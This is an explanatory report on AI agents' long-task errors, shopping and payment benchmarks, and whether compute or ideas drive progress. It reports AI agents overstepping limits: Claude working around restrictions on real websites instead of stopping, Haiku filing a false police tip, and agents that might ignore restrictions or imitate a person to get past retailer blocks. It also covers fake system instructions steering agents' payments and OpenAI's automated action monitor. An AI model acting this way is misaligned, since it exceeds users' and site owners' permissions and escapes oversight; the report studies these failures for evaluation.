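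Other failures did not come from accumulated errors. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put too much information in it, and it might have done just as badly on a two-minute version of the task. Agents did best on well-defined work such as coding, and Epoch dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and the standard is high. But a user who delegates an errand also wants a result that nobody has to redo.

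### What this means for the four positions

LeCun's formula, taken literally, predicts far worse results on long tasks than agents now achieve. His underlying worry is better supported, because agents still build on their own mistakes and rarely check for them. His remedy has the same problem, since V-JEPA 2's predictions also get worse the further ahead they extend. A planner can correct itself by observing the world again after each action, and a language model can do the same by taking a new screenshot.

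The best evidence for scaling is how fast the results have improved. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that progress depends less on larger models or longer budgets than on better memory and on catching errors early. Within months, newer models were completing about 50% more tasks. Those models may have had better memory and caught errors earlier, and the companies haven't disclosed how much of the improvement came from size and how much from reinforcement learning on long tasks. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues suggests that larger models complete more consecutive steps correctly, but that training models to reason does more to stop one error from causing another.

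The case for learning from experience is stronger for long tasks than for speech or translation. Finished documents seldom record how someone noticed and undid a mistake, whereas an agent that practises long jobs constantly encounters its own mistakes. Supporters of better software can point to the worker-critic loop and to a simpler change in OSWorld 2.0, where letting Opus 4.8 send several actions at once raised its partial score from 49.3% to 54.8%. Software also controls how much of the history the model sees. The ARC-AGI-3 results favoured keeping an agent's earlier reasoning, but Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that keeping its earlier errors does harm, so a good harness may need to mark or remove them.

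Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same agent on a set of long jobs in three ways, saving the state of the computer at regular points. In the first, the agent would work alone. In the second, a program would check the work at each point and report only whether it was correct so far. In the third, researchers would repair any mistake and erase it from the history before the agent continued. They would repeat this with a small and a large model trained the same way, and with a third model trained to recover from errors.

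If agents could finish most jobs once they were told about a mistake, the missing skill would be detection, and critics and checks in the harness would help more than a bigger model. An agent that knew it was wrong but still couldn't fix the problem would need more ability or more practice. If agents kept failing at the same rate even after researchers had cleaned up every earlier mistake, the cause would be steps that the agents can't do, rather than accumulated errors.

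## Buying, booking and negotiating for a person

When a user asks an agent to buy a washing machine for under $600, delivered by Friday, only some parts of the purchase depend on how good the model is. Even an agent that gets every step right needs a shop that will sell to it and the user's permission to spend the money.

| Part | In the washing-machine order | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
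| Learning what the person wants | finding out that the machine must fit a 60 cm gap | the model, and what the user tells it |
| Searching | finding machines that can arrive by Friday | the model, and which sites admit it |
| Comparing | weighing price against noise and reviews | the model |
| Negotiating | asking for free removal of the old machine | the model, and whether the seller bargains |
| Paying | charging the user's card | banks and payment companies |
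| Proving authority | showing that the user agreed to this price | payment systems, merchants and law |
| Putting mistakes right | returning a machine that doesn't fit | the merchant's policy and consumer law |

A better model could plausibly improve everything down to negotiating. It should also help with the 60 cm gap, since agents in OSWorld 2.0 often guessed when they should have asked. But even a well-written complaint won't help the user if the deadline for returns has passed.

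### Eight successes in a row

The best-known test of this kind of work is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It gives an agent the records of an imaginary shop or airline, tools for changing them and a written policy, while a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one or the other, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The agent passes only if it records the return, changes nothing else and mentions both $54.04 and $41.64.

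The agent in this test works for the company, so the test measures a personal agent's skills only indirectly. The test checks only the final records and the figures in the replies, so an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by processing the return without the customer's confirmation.

People repeat many of their errands, so Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

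C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose three attempts out of four succeed. There are six ways to pick two attempts, and three of those pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because they can test several versions of a program and keep one that works. That makes little sense for a purchase, where every attempt costs money.

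An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 (the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task) of 0.9^8, or about 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, fell between these two patterns. It succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 2%. It must therefore have done some tasks quite reliably and others hardly ever, which a user could accept if they knew which tasks it did reliably.

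Some of the early failures came from faulty tasks rather than from the agents. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrected many of the tasks and added harder ones about banking. When a customer disputes a payment, for example, the agent may have to find the right policy among 698 documents, then block the card, file the dispute and lend the customer the money until the bank decides, all in the correct order.

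At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks. Giving the model exactly the documents it needed raised the best result only to 40%, so most of the failures had causes other than poor search. Around the time of Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra put the room for improvement at about 63 points, which implies a best score near 37%. At the start of December, the top scores in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* were 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3.

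The best score has therefore roughly doubled in less than nine months, although different groups ran the tests. It is still too low for a job that involves other people's money. We also can't infer much about consistency from an average of 51.3%, because it is compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from 0.5% to 51.3%, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. Microsoft's ThinkingBox has a stricter standard. It grades the records an agent leaves behind and tests whether the agent can succeed twenty times in a row (Kundu, 2026, *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*). An agent would need a 96.6% success rate on each attempt to have an even chance of doing that.

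### A market made of agents

Shops may soon use their own agents, and the user's agent would then have to question them and compare their offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a market at Microsoft. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three dishes or services and one or two extras, such as parking. The customer's agent could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay.

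The researchers scored each purchase by how much it benefited the customer:

utility = value × fit − price

Here fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a dish costs $11 on average, its value is $22. A customer who wanted live music is then $10 better off at a restaurant that has it and charges $12, but $9 worse off at one that charges $9 and has no music.

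When given the three businesses that matched best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary search, though the leading commercial models still beat a rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

Customers did worse when their agent's search returned 100 results instead of three. Their total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was on its lowest reasoning setting, so its result may understate what it could do. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they had found.

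The agents also strongly favored the first offer. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, and in its best case it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. If all the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing. In a real market, though, this bias would reward businesses for answering quickly instead of charging less.

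The bias toward first offers doesn't seem to disappear in models that are stronger in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt at manipulation, including invented awards and fake system instructions, but in some conditions it always took the first offer. GPT-4o was much easier to manipulate, and fake instructions often led it to send all its payments to the dishonest business.

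A harness could probably fix much of the problem with first offers by holding payment until several offers had arrived or a deadline had passed. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this, but it would take only a few lines of code. Manipulation is harder to prevent that way, because the agent can't compare businesses without reading what they write.

### What agents pick from a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler choice with a simulator called ACES. They took eight Amazon listings for each kind of product, such as washing machines or toothpaste, and displayed them in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices and ratings, and added labels such as "Sponsored" at random. A model had to pick one product that would suit a typical person.

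Because the changes were random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. They assumed that

chance of choosing product j = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where U adds up the effects of a product's price, rating, labels, position and so on, and the sum covers all eight products. The table uses their estimates to calculate how often each model would choose each position if the products were identical. An unbiased model would choose each one 12.5% of the time.

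| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, far left | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, far right | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Whole bottom row | 23% | 26% | 41% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, putting a product in the top row made up for roughly doubling its price. Telling the models to ignore position helped little, and the bias remained when they received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page.

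Labels also affected the models' choices. If a product had a 10% chance of being selected, an "Overall Pick" label raised that to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to about 8% or 9%. Sellers could also influence the choices by changing product descriptions. When another AI rewrote one product's description, that product's share of purchases rose by between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points on average. Most of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 points.

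Bansal and colleagues found almost no preference for list position in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the models also tested in ACES. Their agents chose among three businesses and could ask questions before paying, whereas the ACES agents had to decide from a single page. More information may weaken the bias. If so, a good harness would make the agent open several product pages before it chooses.

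Newer models made fewer outright mistakes in ACES. When one of several identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed it more than 63% of the time, while GPT-4.1 missed slightly cheaper products about 9% of the time. Models continued to favor certain positions, but the favored positions changed between versions. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row, and the official release favored the top. Both studies tested models from 2025, so today's agents may well have different biases, and users have no easy way to identify them.

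### Real goods and real money

Anthropic has run two experiments with real goods. In one of them, Project Vend, which began in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money within about a month. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to people who asked, and told some customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

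In a second phase with newer models, the shop did much better and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic partly credited better tools and a procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

In Project Deal, in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents negotiated in ordinary language and agreed on 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel runs of the market, the researchers gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus got about $2.70 more for an item when selling and paid about $2.50 less when buying. People represented by Haiku rated their deals about as fair as the others did, so they apparently didn't notice the difference.

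This is good evidence that a stronger model gets better terms, at least among colleagues who trade small items. But when two agents bargain over a price, one side's gain is the other's loss, so much of the advantage would cancel out if every buyer and seller switched to the stronger model. Both sides would still benefit when agents found trades that they both wanted but would not otherwise have had time to arrange.

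### Paying, and proving that the user agreed

In September 2025 OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which was meant to let people complete purchases without leaving ChatGPT, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a shared format for passing orders from agents to merchants. In March 2026 it pulled back, letting merchants use their own checkouts again and concentrating on helping people find products. The hard part of a checkout is keeping stock, taxes and delivery options correct for thousands of shops, and the merchants hold that information, so a weak model probably wasn't the main reason for the change.

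A merchant that receives an order from a piece of software also needs evidence that the customer agreed to it. Google developed its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses "mandates", which are digital documents with a cryptographic signature. The user's device signs a mandate with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that nobody has altered it. For the washing machine, it could work like this:

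1. The user signs an intent mandate for one washing machine, at no more than $600, delivered by Friday.
2. The agent finds a machine, and the merchant signs a cart that lists the exact model and price.
3. If the user is available, they sign the cart too. If not, the agent may go ahead only within the limits of the intent mandate.
4. A payment mandate informs the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

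Signed records can show that a $700 charge broke the user's spending limit, whatever the agent reported, but they can't settle whether a machine is "quiet" enough if that was all the user asked for. American law has long allowed software to form a contract on a person's behalf, and card rules protect people from charges they never authorised. It is less clear who should pay when a user authorised the agent but the agent misunderstood the request.

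Shopify, which provides online shops for other businesses, avoids part of this problem by requiring the buyer's approval. EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026) describes a connection called Shop MCP, which went live on 13 October. An agent can search a catalog of more than a billion products, fill a cart and open the merchant's checkout, but it can't place the order until the shopper approves the amount and the payment method. Shopify previously sent shoppers to the merchant's website to pay, and many gave up there.

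Asking the user to approve the final purchase is a useful check on cost, but it doesn't catch every error. A user may approve a $580 machine without noticing that it is 5 cm too wide. Requiring approval also limits how much time an agent can save, especially on small purchases that a person repeats every week.

### Which shops let agents in

Amazon doesn't accept outside agents. It banned Meta's assistant, Muse, in September, while Shopify welcomed it, according to Goswami's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026). Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

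Other retailers let agents do more. International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) reported on 3 December that Walmart admits approved agents within limits the customer sets. Sunil (2026), in *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*, mentions purchase approvals and privacy safeguards. Walmart also tries to keep dealing with customers directly. When a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout.

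Banks and card companies can also block agents. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) quotes an American Express notice that an agent that signs in with a customer's credentials "may no longer be able to connect".

*Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists security, deliberate policy, and mistaking agents for programs that copy a site's content as reasons for blocking them. Giving agents verifiable identities could prevent that mistake but wouldn't help with a deliberate policy. Amazon is building its own shopping agent and earns a lot from advertising, so it has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. In ACES, a "Sponsored" label made an agent less likely to choose a product, which suggests that advertising might be worth less if agents did the shopping.

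In November 2025 Amazon also sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop from inside a user's Amazon account. Amazon complained that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary browser. In March 2026 a federal judge saw strong evidence that the agent had users' permission but not Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to keep it out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site. An appeals court soon put that order on hold. If other courts also treat the user's permission and the site's as separate, a user's permission won't be enough to let an agent shop everywhere the user can.

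A more capable model might be able to get around a retailer's block, for example by imitating how a person moves the mouse. But this would make the legal problem worse, and the user could lose their account. So a larger model can't properly solve the access problem by itself. It could help indirectly, because if agents became good enough that customers strongly wanted to use them, retailers that blocked them would lose sales.

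### How much agents actually buy

*Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a security company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in traffic from them. Purchases may not have risen as much, because an agent may visit dozens of pages without buying anything. Cheq also sells a product for handling such traffic, so it may have an interest in emphasizing the growth.

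PYMNTS reports that about 61 million American consumers start their shopping research with AI, and that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's website. Because Amazon blocks outside agents, they can't have made most of those purchases. A purchase would count as AI-assisted if someone asked a chatbot which washing machine to buy and then ordered it themselves.

The four Uber rides that agents booked in the week of Halloween are a better kind of evidence because they are completed transactions, but they cover only one company. Merchants' own records would be the best evidence, particularly if they included cancellations and returns. Shopify could supply something like this because it lists Shop MCP orders alongside other sales in each merchant's records.

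### Staying within what the user allowed

An agent that shops successfully may still do something the user never agreed to. OpenAI tests for this with its own benchmark of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra had a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 18.3% for Claude Fable 5. Outsiders can't check how OpenAI chose the tasks.

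If Astra misbehaved at that rate on ordinary errands, a user who delegated five a day would have about 44 incidents a year. The actual rate on such errands should be much lower, because the test tasks were deliberately difficult and OpenAI switched off the usual protections for the comparison, including the policy of asking for confirmation.

AutoReview, software that automatically checks the agent's actions, also reduced the rate of bad outcomes, from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. Adding the check to Sol thus helped about as much as replacing Sol with Astra. The check helped Astra much less, though even that reduction could matter a great deal where mistakes are expensive. OpenAI credits its alignment training for Astra's better behavior, so the improvement is weak evidence that making models larger helps.

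Accidents have already happened outside simulated tests. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

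In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called unacceptable. The usual measures of skill, such as a benchmark that checks only whether an agent submitted a form, would count this as a success.

Such failures seem fairly common in other tests. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports safety failures in 15.7% of attempts, based on 53,100 runs across 12 models. Even the best agents, led by Astra, failed nearly four tasks in ten. Tests define safety failures differently, so the 15.7% figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's 2.4%, but it does make it unwise to rely on the lower figure alone.

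### Testing better models against better access

Larger models would probably make fewer of the remaining errors. Project Deal suggests that they bargain better, and ACES found fewer plain mistakes in newer models. There is weaker evidence that scaling would reduce biases in what agents choose, and a rule in the harness might work sooner. Refunds, proof of authority and whether a shop admits agents depend largely on other organisations.

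A field trial could measure how much model size and access each matter. Several hundred households would have an agent make real purchases and bookings, and a group of shops and clinics would agree to take part. The researchers would randomly assign each household a small or a large model, trained the same way and running in the same harness. They would also randomly assign each errand either ordinary access, with whatever obstacles the public website presents, or full access, with live stock data, a signed mandate and a simple way to cancel. Users would do some errands themselves as a comparison.

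The trial should check whether users got everything they asked for, how the price they paid compared with the best offer a careful person could find, and how long it took to fix mistakes. It should also record whether users kept what the agent bought. Monthly errands would have to run for at least eight months to give a real pass^8.

Measuring the rate of unauthorised actions takes a larger sample because they should be rare. If an agent completes N transactions without one, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. They would need about 3,000 such transactions to show that the rate is below one in a thousand, and many more to show that an agent is safe enough for payments where a single mistake would be ruinous.

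If the large model did as well with ordinary access as the small one did with full access, better models could make up for much of the access that merchants don't provide. If both models failed at the same logins and blocked checkouts, merchants, banks and courts would have to do most of the remaining work. The large model might also complete more errands by ignoring restrictions, so the trial has to count an errand as a failure if the agent exceeded its permission, even if the order arrives on time.

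## How much of the progress came from more computing

GPT-6 Astra is a better agent than GPT-5.6 Sol, but users can't tell why just from switching. The two models may differ in size, training text, network design and amount of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI hasn't published the details. Researchers have still found ways to estimate how much of AI progress came from computing and how much from ideas, mostly by studying models whose training is public.

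### Counting in doublings

The usual method is to measure how much less computing a newer training recipe needs to reach the same error. Suppose last year's recipe needs 100 units of computing to bring a model's error down to 1.9, and this year's needs 50. The new recipe is twice as efficient, so a model trained with it on 400 units will be as good as one trained with the old recipe on 800.

The total improvement is eightfold, or three doublings. Two came from spending four times as much on computing and one came from the better recipe, so ideas get a third of the credit:

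share from ideas = ln(gain in efficiency) / ln(total gain) = ln 2 / ln 8 = 1/3

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to more than 200 published test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a roughly 90,000-fold reduction over 11 years. The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, and halving every 14 months would give a reduction of only about 700-fold. They also found that growth in computing had contributed more to progress than these improvements in methods.

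### Ideas that pay off only at scale

The doubling example assumes that the new recipe saves half the computing whether the model is tiny or huge. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this assumption fails for the most important improvements. They compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. At the level of performance a transformer reaches with 10^15 operations, all the improvements they tested saved a factor of only about 7.9. At 10^16 operations, they say, progress in methods could amount to as little as 20 times, which is less than the progress in hardware. (GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 operations.)

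This happens when a new design makes the error curve steeper. Suppose the avoidable error falls as C^−0.05 with an old design and as C^−0.06 with a new one, where C is the amount of computing and both designs have the same avoidable error at C = 1. The old design needs C^1.2 units of computing to match the new one at C units, so the new design saves a factor of C^0.2. That saving grows from a factor of 10 at 100,000 units to a factor of 100 at 10 billion units, without any further invention.

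Now suppose a company starts with the old design and 100,000 units of computing, and ends with the new design and 10 billion. The old design would have needed 10^12 units to do as well, so the total gain is seven factors of ten. If the company changed the design first, the design contributed one of the seven and the extra computing contributed six. If it added the computing first, the computing contributed five and the design two. Both counts are correct, so there is no single right answer to how much of the progress came from scale.

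Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing LSTMs with transformers accounts for 72% of the gain in efficiency at 2023 levels of computing, measured in doublings. Most of the rest came from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice on how to divide computing between model size and training text with the more even split recommended by Hoffmann and colleagues. This second change also matters more as computing grows. After a millionfold increase, a developer who followed the old advice would have a model nearly 30 times too large.

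Believers in scale can point out that the transformer would have been a modest improvement without huge amounts of computing, and those who want new designs can reply that most of that computing would have been wasted on LSTMs. Progress that depends on two or three rare inventions is also harder to predict than a steady halving, every eight months, of the computing needed to reach a given level of performance.

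The ambiguity is smaller over short periods. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies compare their recipes every few months. Their computing doesn't grow much in that time, so the order of the changes has little effect on the result. The companies may therefore have a fairly clear idea of where their recent gains came from.

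### The part that came from better text

The choice of training text is separate from both computing and network design. To separate its effect from the rest, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took public training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, such as an old recipe with new text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy question sets, because prediction errors aren't comparable between models trained on different text.

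Over six years, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it a further 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times. Roughly two-thirds of the doublings in efficiency came from the text.

These models used at most 10^19 operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, better recipes could help a good deal more in a full-sized model. The comparison also starts in 2019, after the transformer had replaced the LSTM. Still, the result fits poorly with the narrow view of scaling, in which a developer adds more data of the same kind, because someone had to work out better ways to collect and filter the text.

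### Reinforcement learning has a different curve

In reinforcement learning, developers usually track the share of problems a model solves, which can't rise above 100%. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. An S-shaped curve fitted the results more reliably than the power law that people use for pre-training:

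R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and C is the amount of computing spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises.

For example, suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 70%, with C_mid at 10,000 hours on a graphics processor and B = 1. It would solve 50% of the problems after 10,000 hours. The next four doublings would add about 7, 5, 4 and 2 points, bringing it to 68% after 160,000 hours. More computing could then add only about two points, unless the developer changed something that raised the ceiling.

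That ceiling applies to a particular model and training recipe. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says in a summary added later that Khatri and colleagues' study used more than 400,000 processor-hours, and that increasing the size of the model helped most. A large mixture-of-experts model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning to match one with 8 billion parameters, and then surpassed it. Pre-training a bigger model can therefore reduce the reinforcement learning needed later, so the benefits of the two stages don't simply add up. The test problems resembled the training problems, so it remains unclear how well such training prepares an agent for unfamiliar tasks.

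*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the ceiling look less certain. It reports that the curve usually flattens only with far more computing than most researchers can afford. Before that, a simpler rule, that every doubling of computing adds the same number of points, fits just as well. In the example above, this rule, fitted to the results at 10,000 and 20,000 hours, predicts 63% at 40,000 hours, and the S-curve predicts 62%. At 160,000 hours the predictions are 77% and 68%. Early results therefore can't show how high the ceiling is. The study found that predictions in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the computing they were based on, but predictions varied more in coding and planning, which are closer to what a personal agent does.

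Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed the half-life rule for long tasks, has argued that gains from reinforcement learning take far more computing than similar gains from pre-training. One reason is that a success-or-failure reward carries little information. If an agent completes a booking form in three attempts out of ten, each result carries at most 0.88 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The agent may have to generate 50,000 tokens to get that result, whereas in pre-training the model gets a correction for every token of text.

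The comparison exaggerates the difference, because many of those corrections concern wording that doesn't matter, while the single bit records whether the booking worked. But Ord's main point fits both curves. Even under the more optimistic rule, in which every doubling of computing adds the same number of points, each further gain takes twice as much computing as the last. Reinforcement learning could bring large gains quickly while it used a small share of the computing, but such gains will be harder to achieve once it uses a large share.

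Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, points out that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's had a similar one in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. If reinforcement learning on reasoning caused both speed-ups, it may have given each company a single lasting increase in speed, and a company that has already had its increase shouldn't count on another.

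### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released figures that help separate pre-training from what follows it. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should track how well their models predict text and use the measure in shared safety standards. Log-perplexity is the average error L in the pre-training formula, so perplexity is e^L.

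According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these scores, the typical probability that the model gives to the right token is 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Most of that improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) how little it changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning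 and other training done after pretraining.

The sudden drop in 2026 supports the view that pre-training still had a long way to go, but it doesn't show that more computing caused the drop. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes that OpenAI had trouble enlarging its pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing at once. On that account, research and computing both contributed to the drop, and both sides of the dispute were right.

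OpenAI also measured the error on a small sample of its own code. Ord suspects this distorted the shape of the curve, partly because recent models train on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that code, web pages and other text gave much the same results for models whose weights are public. This weakens the objection, though Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's own models.

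### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that the measure is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. His main objection is that it misses everything the model learns from reinforcement learning. The scores below come from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

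| Model | Pre-training error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

(Each company measures the error with its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.)

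Comparing GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 comes close to a natural experiment. GPT-4.5 had better pre-training than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. o3 had almost the same pre-training error as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. But o3 also reasons at length before it answers, so some of the gain comes from extra computing at the time of use. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing each step took. If o3's reinforcement learning took a tenth of the computing that went into GPT-4.5, it was a very efficient way to improve the model. If it took ten times as much, Ord's complaint would look right.

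Ivanov estimated how much of the improvement across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 pre-training doesn't explain. Among models with the same log-perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text), scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) didn't depend on better prediction. The other half isn't all due to more computing, since better training text and model designs also reduce prediction error. The split may be different for closed models.

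Kaplan's other objections concern limits on AI development. A company could change its score by adjusting how it trains or tests a model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give some correct tokens zero probability, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. A limit on pre-training error would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

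### Google's explanation

Google's safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its newest model at the time, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" from the use of AI. The model scored above Google's own trend, and Decrypt reported in October that the company credited this to more computing and more organisational investment.

This is the most direct statement from a large company that computing drove a recent gain, but "organisational investment" could include almost anything. If Google hired more researchers and they improved the recipe, the investment paid for ideas rather than computing. In late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu put the emphasis elsewhere, calling AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true if AI's help came mostly after Argon, or if it sped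 up parts of the work but not the whole.

### The comparison that nobody has published

Outsiders don't know how many parameters the leading models have, how much text they trained on or how much computing went into each stage. They also can't see the failed attempts, which are part of the work of finding a better recipe. The companies have a commercial reason to keep quiet, and Pachocki admits that even OpenAI's single curve gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

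Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same curve plotted against training computation instead of release dates. If all the models fell on one line, computation would explain the improvement in pre-training. If newer models had a lower error than older ones trained with the same amount of computation, the gap would measure the contribution of better training recipes and text.

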